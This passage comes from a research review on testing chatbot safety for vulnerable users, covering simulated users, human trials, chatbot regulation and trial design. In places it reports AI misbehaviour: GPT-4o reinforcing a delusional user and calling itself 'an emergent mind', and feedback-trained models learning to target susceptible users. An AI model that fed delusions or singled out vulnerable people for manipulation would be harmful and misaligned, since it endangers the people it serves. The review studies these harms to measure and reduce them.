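| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More safety, slightly less risk |

GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. It denied being conscious when asked with no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when asked with the full history. A test with single messages would have badly underestimated its risk, and would also have underestimated how protective the two safest models could be. A long history gives a model more delusional material to imitate, but also more evidence that the user is unwell. The safer models often acknowledged the mistakes in the earlier replies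 as if they were their own, and used the established relationship to encourage Lee to seek help.

These results come from one invented user with one central delusion. The researchers collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, although replies were mostly consistent in the two cases they repeated. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the small number of models and the improvised script. The safest models' scores are also somewhat artificial, because Claude Opus 4.5 would probably not have encouraged Lee for 116 turns and so would rarely face this history unless he brought it from another chatbot. That does happen, as with the user who pasted a ritual message into new conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality.

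### A user for tests that last months

Lee's 116 turns are still a single conversation. A test for a long-term harm needs a simulated user who returns over weeks or months and may be different each time. The model of this user needs to include the person's circumstances and vulnerability, a state that the chatbot's replies can change, a life between sessions, memory, and the option to leave. None of the tests described so far includes all five.

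The judge, like the simulated user, needs to know the user's circumstances and vulnerability. In Kempermann and colleagues' study of health and money advice, knowing the situation of highly vulnerable users lowered the judge's ratings by about two points out of seven. When the researchers added five facts about these users to the question, a judge with the full profile still rated the new replies about a point lower than a judge without it. The choice of facts did not seem to be the problem. Of the five facts that people said they were most likely to mention when asking about health, an average of 4.5 were also among the five that professionals considered most relevant. A few facts may not be enough to convey how someone's problems combine.

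A test also needs to report results for susceptible users separately. In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that training on user feedback could teach models to target susceptible simulated users. If such users are rare, a model could treat them badly and still have a good average score.

**A state that changes.** In *Lost in Delusion*, the user's distress worsens on a fixed schedule. An excellent reply on the sixth turn can't prevent the crisis on the thirteenth. This keeps the comparison between chatbots fair, but it means the test can't measure whether a chatbot makes the user better or worse. For that, the user's state after each turn has to depend on the reply:

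state after the turn = f(state before the turn, chatbot's reply).

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated user that comes closer to this. It represents a person as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which of these cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious. One model builds the network from a description of the person. Another plays the person, and before each message it writes down which parts of the network are active. The simulated user may be unaware of some links at first, and these can emerge when the conversation touches on them.

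To train the second model, the researchers had the first one reconstruct the network from each finished conversation, and scored the conversation higher if the reconstruction was closer. This rewards behaviour that fits the network, but can't show that the network describes people accurately. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed four kinds of simulated patient. They rated SimAI the most authentic, at 4.6 out of 5, but gave it 3.9 for staying consistently in role, compared with 4.5 for the best alternative.

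Li and colleagues then used 42 such users to repeat part of the work by Nicholls and colleagues. Of the three models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk in both studies. With the SimAI users, GPT-4o had a higher risk than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the earlier study found no significant difference between those two. Even partial agreement between the automatic method and a researcher playing the user is encouraging, because researchers can't improvise thousands of long conversations. But during a SimAI conversation, the parts of the network that are active can change, while the links between them stay fixed. A chatbot can therefore trigger a person's existing habit of avoiding friends but can't create the links for that habit in someone who never had it. Many long-term harms would consist of new links of this kind.

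**Life between sessions.** A second rule has to carry the user from one session to the next:

state at the next session = g(state at the end of the last one, events since).

A user's loneliness might fall by 6 points during each weekly session and return to its previous level by the next day. If relying on the chatbot also weakens their friendships, adding 1 point of lasting loneliness a week, they will be 20 points lonelier after 20 weeks, even though every transcript shows them feeling better at the end than at the start. A simulation that starts each session as soon as the previous one ends would miss this harm. The second rule should also allow for good events, such as a new job or a call from a sister. Otherwise, every decline or recovery will count as an effect of the chatbot.

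The numbers in these rules should come from studies of people. The seven-day loneliness experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors suggests how much relief lasts until the next day, and the two-week break from AI gives a rough idea of how much people's contact with others changes. Without such evidence, a six-month simulation would mainly repeat its designer's assumptions.

The simulated user and the chatbot both need to remember earlier conversations. A user who remembers last week's advice may return to say that it failed, and a chatbot that remembers a user's delusion from last week may build on it or recognise a worsening pattern. VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh, which makes the results easier to compare but prevents it from testing these effects. The simulated user's memory should be imperfect, because people forget qualifications and remember the parts they liked. By the following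 week, a user could remember "this might be worth discussing with your doctor" as "the AI agreed with me".

**The option to leave.** In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user can stop early when the chatbot has failed. In VERA-MH, the user can stop when the chatbot no longer seems useful, which is closer to what people do. Belli and colleagues added this option after earlier simulated users had been unrealistically polite, thanking the chatbot profusely. Many conversations with the new simulated users ended in apparent frustration.

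How much harm a user is exposed to depends partly on when they stop using a chatbot. Suppose that chatbot A gives a harmful reply in 2 percent of conversations and its users stay for 100 conversations, while chatbot B does so in 10 percent but its users leave after five. In a test of single conversations, A would appear five times safer. But A's users would receive an average of two harmful replies each before leaving, compared with 0.5 for B's users.

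Where users go after they leave a chatbot also matters. A chatbot that answers every mention of despair with the same helpline number may pass a safety test and still drive people away. Some of them will call a friend or a doctor, and others will open an app that agrees with everything they say. A simulation that ends when the user leaves would record these outcomes as the same.

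## How far simulated users behave like people

A safety test with simulated users can predict what happens to real users only if the two behave alike. Several teams have compared them directly, mostly on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or writing code.

A simulated user can be realistic in at least three ways. It may sound like a person, with messages of similar length, tone and spelling. It may react like a person from turn to turn, for example by objecting when the chatbot makes a mistake. Or it may change like a person over weeks, for example by coming to trust the chatbot more and calling friends less. A simulated user that is realistic in one way may not be in another. For example, it may make convincing typing errors but accept every piece of advice.

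### The same 165 tasks with people and with models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench, a test in which an AI customer-service agent handles requests about flights and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 American adults played the customer, with three people attempting each of the 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

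They summarise the comparison in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores concern behaviour. If a feature has the value H for people and M for a model, the score for that feature is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 15.3 percent of people's messages contained polite words such as "please", compared with 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48. Very short messages were 29.0 percent of the messages people sent and 1.0 percent of those GPT-4o sent, which gives a score of about 7. The fifth score is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with the model, averaged across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

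The column for people in the next table shows how closely separate groups of people matched each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information users give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
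| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

All six parts of the index count equally, and style alone accounts for about 42 percent of the model's shortfall. A safety researcher may care more about how a simulated user reacts to a bad reply than how often it writes "please", so the individual scores are more useful than the index. The score for reactions is one of the least certain. It counts words of frustration or blame in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error.

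The models were generally too cooperative. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed little more than a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full, friendly sentences, confirmed every detail and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative.

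This cooperation made the agent look more successful. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models simulating the user, reaching up to 77.8 percent. The models also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 percent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 percent for overall performance, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

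"Success" here means that the agent left the company's records in the expected state and gave the required information. People considered 70.6 percent of the officially failed conversations successful, so the inflated success rate isn't a direct measure of customer satisfaction. The human baseline is also imperfect, because participants were acting out written instructions with nothing at stake. The researchers also kept only conversations that passed an automatic check for good role-play, which may have removed some of the careless or confused people an agent would meet in practice.

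Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt about twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Right on average, wrong about particular users

A simulator can predict an agent's average success rate correctly while being wrong about its success rate at particular levels of difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, chosen so that a GPT-4o agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 50 percent. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time, but the prediction at a given level of difficulty was wrong by an average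 of 11.7 percentage points. The overall average was still accurate because overestimates at some levels offset underestimates at others.

Some of this error is noise, because the researchers estimated each task's difficulty from only five simulated conversations. If a task's true success rate were 15 percent, all five conversations would fail 44 percent of the time, and the task would look impossible.

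Noise of this kind can't explain the differences between groups, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. For Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, and the simulation's average error was 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 33.4 percent of the time for these speakers and 52.1 percent for speakers of Standard American English. The gap between dialects remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, although the groups may have differed in other ways. The simulated users were also a poor match for young Indian participants, with an error of 18.9 points. A developer relying on the simulation would not have learned that the agent served some customers much worse.

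Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole range of behaviour instead of averages. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, responded and gave context, and software sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, one measure of the gap is

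sum over all groups of P(c) × ln[P(c)/Q(c)].

One measure of the gap between real and simulated users is large when a simulator rarely produces behaviour that is common among real users (low recall). Swapping the real and simulated distributions gives a second measure, which is large when the simulator often produces behaviour that real users rarely show (low precision). On coding tasks, the first measure was 0.025 between two matched sets of real users and about 0.26 for the best simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, missed terse and commanding users and produced too many enthusiastic and grateful ones.

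Even this approach can overlook the users who matter most for safety. Suppose that 1 percent of real users are vulnerable in some way, and a simulator produces them only 0.01 percent of the time but is otherwise perfect. The measure would be

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) ≈ 0.04,

not much more than the difference between two sets of real users. But if a chatbot harms one in five vulnerable users and one in a thousand others, the true rate of harm is about 3 in 1,000, and the simulation would put it at about 1 in 1,000. Two thirds of the harm would fall on people who are almost absent from the test.

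Many simulators behave alike, which limits the protection gained from using several. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, 30 percent of comparisons between simulators showed only a small difference. If a chatbot appears safe in tests with five similar simulators, the tests may all be missing the same users. Randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 brought the range of behaviour only slightly closer to that of real users.

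### What a detailed persona adds

Safety researchers have too few vulnerable users to test with, so they simulate them with personas, which may not behave like real people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a comparison called RealSim from about 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them about mental health, across 16 areas. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot. Three models did so twice, once as a generic human user and once with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

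Simulated users generally gave more praise, made fewer grammatical errors and revealed more about themselves than real users did. Adding a persona made the pattern of personal disclosure less realistic for all three models. GPT-5.2's score on this measure rose from 58 to 92, where 0 means identical to real users and 100 means completely different. With a persona, GPT-5.2 also wrote an average of 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 659 without one and 150 for real users.

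A simulated user may make a chatbot look safer than it is by disclosing more than a real person would. Someone with debts and a chronic illness may ask about a loan without mentioning either, but a simulated user with the same problems may volunteer both in the first message and receive suitably cautious advice.

### A more favourable verdict

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people learned mathematics or wrote documents with one of nine AI assistants. A GPT-4o simulator then repeated the tasks, and a language model rated the assistants. When the simulator had a detailed profile of the user, these ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, and without the profile at 0.61 and 0.55. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33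 for a human one.

The disagreement arises mainly because a correlation of this kind measures whether assistants rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. Suppose three assistants succeed with 50, 60 and 70 percent of people, but with 64, 74 and 84 percent of simulated users. The correlation is perfect, even though every simulated success rate is 14 points too high. Zhou and colleagues found inflation of that size, which SimulatorArena's main measure could not have detected.

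The profiles also gave the simulator an advantage, because Dou and colleagues extracted each one from the real conversation that the simulator was about to imitate. Each profile included what the student understood and how they asked for help, which nobody knows about a user who has not yet talked to the chatbot.

The correlations are also based on 27 averages, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two small Phi-3 models. A simulator that ranked those two last and everything else at random would reach a correlation of about 0.52 on average, so much of the 0.70 may come from ranking those two models low.

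The results still support using simulators to narrow down a long list of assistants for tasks like these, but not to estimate how often something goes wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a simulation can produce the right result without realistic conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

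### Simulators trained on people's messages

Most simulated users are models trained to be helpful assistants, which may explain why they are so polite. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small Llama model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They summarised what the user wanted in each of almost 344,000 WildChat conversations, then trained the model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. UserLM-8b also learned when to end a conversation, whereas assistant models playing users seldom end one.

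A detector of AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80 percent chance of being human-written, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4o's and 90 percent for real users'. When an assistant could not answer a question and suggested another subject, UserLM-8b kept to its original goal in 95 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on this test, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

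AI systems commonly handle a worrying request by steering the user towards something else, such as calling a friend. In safety tests, a simulated user that gives up its goal more easily than a person would will make this approach look more effective than it is.

A GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4 percent on mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, and 74.6 percent when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But no people attempted the same tasks, so the score with human users could be closer to either figure. A simulated user can also lower the score by being confusing in ways that people aren't.

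Later comparisons suggest that this happens. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b's index was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues tested four specially trained simulators, and success rates were lower with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to difficulty following complex instructions. UserLM-8b did much better in RealSim and on the writing tasks used by Mehri and colleagues, but both comparisons drew on WildChat, the source of its training data. Training on real messages seems to help most when the test resembles the training conversations, few of which would come from people in a crisis.

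### Simulated patients and real outcomes

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of simulating depressed patients for counsellor training, using seven language models. A classifier labelled each message by whether the patient was stuck in a problem, beginning to reflect on it or showing real change. More than 40 percent of human patients were still stuck throughout the first 16 turns, but simulated patients had begun to move on by about the third. The simulated patients also became cheerful too quickly and varied less from one another than the human patients did. The benchmark's ranking of the simulators closely matched the preferences of 20 mental health professionals.

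The human patients in this comparison came from crowdsourced and acted conversations, not clinical records. The simulated patients talked to a language model, while the human patients had different counsellors, which may explain some of the simulated patients' faster progress. Still, a simulated depressed user who feels better by the third turn would make almost any chatbot look helpful. Tests such as *Lost in Delusion*, in which distress worsens on a fixed schedule, avoid this particular problem.

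One simulated-user test has been checked against people's responses. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counted how often four AI systems showed 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. They then had 1,101 people talk to an AI that showed either many or few of these behaviours, and found that people's impressions of how human it was matched the measurements. This supports using the test to predict first impressions, but it doesn't show whether those impressions lead to dependence months later.

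The next table shows which kinds of realism each study examined in its simulated users.

| Study | Sounding like a user | Reacting like one within a conversation | Changing like one over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including effects on the agent's success | No |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Yes | Mainly through the agent's success and errors | No |
| Mehri and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as part of overall behaviour | No |
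| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through feedback and requests | No |
| Dou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including ratings of assistants | No |
| Naous and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including keeping to a goal | No |
| Hoang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, over 16 turns | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

None of these studies or the safety tests described earlier compares simulated vulnerable users with what later happened to real vulnerable people, or checks whether chatbots that score badly with these simulated users harm more real ones. The doctors' ratings in SIM-VAIL are a useful check, but they are still opinions about text.

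### A check against a completed trial

Researchers could test the missing kind of realism without a new trial by using a simulator to reproduce a finished one. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good candidate because participants answered the same questions repeatedly and few dropped out. The AI was an openly available model, so simulated users could talk to the same warm and cold versions. The conversations are personal, but the team that holds them could run the comparison on its own computers.

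It could work as follows.

1. Split the participants at random into two halves. Use one half to adjust the simulator and keep the other hidden.
2. Create a simulated user for each hidden participant from the survey they completed before the first session, with nothing taken from their conversations.
3. Have each simulated user hold 20 sessions with the version of the AI that the participant used, choosing subjects from the same menu and answering the same questions on the same days.
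4. Record the predictions, then compare them with the hidden participants' answers.

The most important comparison is between warm and cold versions of a chatbot, because developers mainly use such tests to choose between versions. A simulator should reproduce the findings that warm versions were more engaging but their lead shrank over time, that people felt sadder when conversations with them ended, and that emotional health did not differ between the warm and cold versions. A simulator that predicted damage to emotional health would fail, even if its conversations were plausible. The simulated users should also vary as people do, and include some like the 23 percent who liked the AI less over time but wanted it more.

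The simulator would also have to beat simple alternatives. A rule that predicts no change in anyone's health would correctly predict no difference in emotional health, so the outcomes that did change are a better test. A language model may also have seen the published results during training, so researchers could use a model trained before publication, or a finished trial whose results haven't been published.

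Even if a simulator passed, the trial would not show whether it was accurate for the users who most concern safety researchers. Only about 80 people in the trial used AI every day for company or emotional support. Around 40 of them would be in the hidden half, with about 16 assigned to warm versions and 16 to cold ones. With groups that small, the estimated difference between them could be off by about 0.7 standard deviations either way, so the trial could not distinguish an accurate simulator of these people from a very inaccurate one. Researchers would need to combine several trials, or run one that recruits isolated people and offers them clinical support.

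## Testing remedies on human outcomes

Simulated users can show whether a remedy changes a chatbot's replies, but finding out whether it helps people requires testing it on them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which the replies looked safe and most participants acted on them, but with no apparent lasting benefit.

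In July 2025, 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent answered a second survey.

A filter checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the researchers later reviewed the replies it had flagged. They judged 0.09 percent of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one of these. The conversations were safe by the usual standards, although the count of 22 leaves out any harmful replies the filter missed, and the experts whose ratings trained the filter had often disagreed with one another.

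At the second survey, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. More than 60 percent followed the advice even when an automatic grader had rated it high-stakes. But on a combined score from ten questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation (−0.09) and no different at follow-up (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

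People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Without the hobby group, the researchers might have credited the advice for the improvement. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Transcripts contain none of this information, so even careful grading would miss it.

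Both kinds of conversation in the trial were with GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether either was better than no conversation. In every condition, 6 to 8 percent of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. The hobby group had only about 256 members, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of three percentage points in that rate.

Luettgau and colleagues also tested a remedy by having half of the people with a problem talk to a version of GPT-4o that had extra instructions to be safe. The instructions had no detectable effect on how many replies the filter flagged or on wellbeing. But harmful replies were already rare and the filter removed them, so there was very little harm left for the instructions to prevent.

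### Reminders and break prompts

Legislators have already made some remedies compulsory. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

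New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers users of all ages but doesn't mention breaks. Operators must state at the start of an interaction that the user is not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required only once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California's governor has since signed bills, in September 2026, that include limits on children's chatbot sessions.

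No published trial appears to have tested how reminders that a chatbot isn't human affect users' wellbeing. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that the reminders will work. People in relationships with chatbots generally already know that the chatbot isn't human. Some confide in it *because* it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so the reminders could increase attachment instead of reducing it.

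Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could hurt someone whose main support is a chatbot, by making that person feel more alone. In the worst case, they suggest, it could encourage a suicidal wish to join the chatbot. One young person expressed that wish in a final message, though the message isn't evidence that a reminder contributed to the death. Reminders could plausibly help or harm, which is a good reason to run a trial.

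The timing of a reminder may matter as much as its wording. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see California's break prompt. Chandra and colleagues warned their modelled user about the chatbot's tendency to agree, which is different from a notice that the chatbot is not human.

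There is a case for legislating before the evidence is available. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It accepts that these laws may rely on "untested policy solutions", but argues that legislators waited too long to act on social media. It also recommends that legislators review the effects of each law after it comes into force.

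SB 243 will provide little material for such a review. From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. More referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the software had become better at detecting them, or that the app had gained users. The reports won't include what happened to anyone after a referral.

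### Changes to the replies

Companies have mostly tested their remedies by evaluating chatbots' replies. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies in conversations involving psychosis or mania, self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. It estimated that the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards. Nicholls and colleagues' test with an invented user gives some independent support, since GPT-5.2 Instant encouraged the user's delusion far less than GPT-4o did. But neither result shows that any user fared better. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the update to a random half of users first and surveying a sample from each half.

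The best human evidence on less sycophantic settings comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. People who used the neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than people who used the sycophantic one.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer an optional mode, trained and judged on later outcomes such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards a goal. Users could have the AI carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. Giving users these choices avoids forcing criticism on people who don't want it, but the people who most need a less agreeable chatbot may be the least likely to switch the mode on.

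Another approach is to make users stop and think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six ways of adding small obstacles to a conversation, meant to reduce unthinking reliance without discouraging use. The designers rejected ideas such as shaking text or replacing some nouns with symbols, because these only made replies hard to read. Such obstacles should be tested the way Bastani and colleagues tested their tutor with guardrails, by measuring how well people later perform without AI.

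### The missing baseline in the EU's manipulation ban

A remedy trial has an obvious comparator, the same product without the remedy. The comparator can be less clear in law. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Tappin points out that this test is counterfactual, but that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify the alternative to compare against. A company can break the rule without intending to, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of its global turnover.

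Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 people with debts take out a ruinous loan after consulting a chatbot that plays on their fears. If they had used a neutral version of the chatbot, 20 would have done so, and if they had used an ordinary web search, 35 would have. The chatbot therefore caused ten ruinous loans compared with the neutral version, but prevented five compared with the search.

The neutral version seems the better baseline if the purpose is to deter manipulative design, because otherwise a company could defend its product by pointing to bad advice elsewhere. It would also let regulators use the same experiments that developers run to compare versions.

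### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare the averages of two equal groups, they then need about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

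For a harm that either happens to a person or doesn't, the calculation uses its rate without the remedy (p₁) and with it (p₂):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| What the trial should detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of d = 0.2 | 390 |
| A difference of d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
| A harm falling from 1 in 50 people to 1 in 100 | 2,300 |
| A harm falling from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |

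Some trials are far too small to detect the effects that matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with Replika against playing games. It had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. With about 91 people in each group, the trial had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.41 standard deviations or more, which is four times the effect on loneliness of two weeks without AI. The plan for the large French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), allowed for 4,000 people remaining in each group at the end.

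Optional remedies are especially hard to test. Since users decide whether to switch on a wellbeing mode, researchers can only randomly choose whom to offer it to, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If one person in ten accepts, and those who do benefit by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups is 0.02. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group.

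Remedies for rare harms are even harder to test. In the last row of the table, about 47 of the 47,000 people without the remedy would be harmed, compared with about 24 of the 47,000 with the remedy. The result depends on about 23 people, or 0.05 percent of a group. If the people who are harmed are also the ones who stop answering surveys, a tiny difference in dropout between the groups could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. Paying each participant $100, as Fang and colleagues did, would cost $9.4 million for 94,000 people.

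Researchers can shrink such a trial by recruiting people at high risk. If the harm affects 1 in 50 of them, 2,300 participants per group are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The result would apply to people like them, and the researchers would be responsible for many participants who might become seriously ill.

A large company could instead run the experiment on its own platform. It would need 94,000 people, fewer than one in 4,000 of the 400 million who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, and companies often release updates to some users before others anyway. But chat logs don't record what happens outside the chat, so the company would also have to survey its users or, with their consent, link their accounts to health records.

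### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

A proxy can make a rare or distant harm easier to study, if it happens more often or sooner. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors set out when this works. Researchers first take a group of people for whom they have both the early measures, S, and the later outcome, Y, and work out the average outcome for each combination of early measures:

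h(S) = average of Y among people with early measures S.

They then run a short trial, calculate h(S) for each participant, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot repeatedly confirms delusional ideas to 5 percent of its users during their first month. Of these users, 1 in 100 later has a psychiatric crisis, compared with 1 in 2,000 of the others. The overall rate is

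0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00098,

or about 1 in 1,000. If a remedy halves the share of users who receive such replies to 2.5 percent, the predicted rate falls to about 0.00074, a reduction of roughly a quarter. A trial would need only about 900 people per group to detect the change in replies.

The prediction is correct only if the remedy affects crises entirely through the early measures, so that once researchers know someone's early measures, knowing whether that person had the remedy doesn't improve their prediction of the outcome. The link between early measures and outcome must also be the same in both sets of people. The first requirement fails if users who are already becoming ill prompt the chatbot to give delusional replies, because the remedy would change what they read but many would have the same crisis anyway.

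A proxy can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Osmonbekov reports that people in the French trial who had daily personal conversations with an AI rated them as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. But they also became lonelier and saw less of friends and family. A developer using pleasantness as the proxy would have concluded that the conversations were doing good. Among the students in the UBC Psychology study, better mood after a chat also did not predict less loneliness.

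Athey and her co-authors had more success by combining several early measures. They showed that employment records from the first year and a half after a Californian job-training programme would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. But early employment is a natural proxy for later employment. Chatbot researchers have no early measure so closely related to a psychiatric crisis, and they need records of many people who had a crisis to learn which measures predict one. Finding a proxy for a rare harm therefore still requires at least one very large study, but researchers could then use the proxy in many small trials.

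### Consent, stopping rules and withheld safeguards

Researchers can easily ask for consent when they recruit participants, but getting it from a platform's users is harder. Few people expect a company to ask permission before every change to its software, but an experiment that might affect someone's mental health, or that needs their health records, goes beyond ordinary product testing. One solution is to invite users to join a standing research group, tell them what kinds of change they may see, and let them leave at any time. Those who join may differ from other users, so the company would lose some of the advantage of testing on everyone.

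Keeping participants' conversations private can make it harder to protect them from harm. Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations in their study. This probably helped participants speak freely, but the researchers couldn't have noticed if a conversation went badly wrong. Luettgau and colleagues checked every reply automatically, told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave everyone information about mental health support. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results describe people who were better protected than ordinary customers at the time.

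Before a trial starts, the researchers should agree on when they would stop it early. If they test for a difference five times during the trial and stop the first time p falls below 0.05, their chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent instead of 5, so repeated checks need a stricter standard than a single one. An independent committee can review the results at a few fixed dates and require stronger evidence at the early ones. Waiting for statistical significance would be indefensible for suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies, so clinicians should review each case as it happens.

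Withholding a safeguard from some users in a trial is acceptable only while there is real doubt about whether it works. Notices telling users that a chatbot is not human meet that condition, because informed people disagree about whether they help or harm. But every group should have crisis-line referrals for suicidal users, which SB 243 requires. Researchers could still compare two ways of making the referral to find out which leads more people to call.

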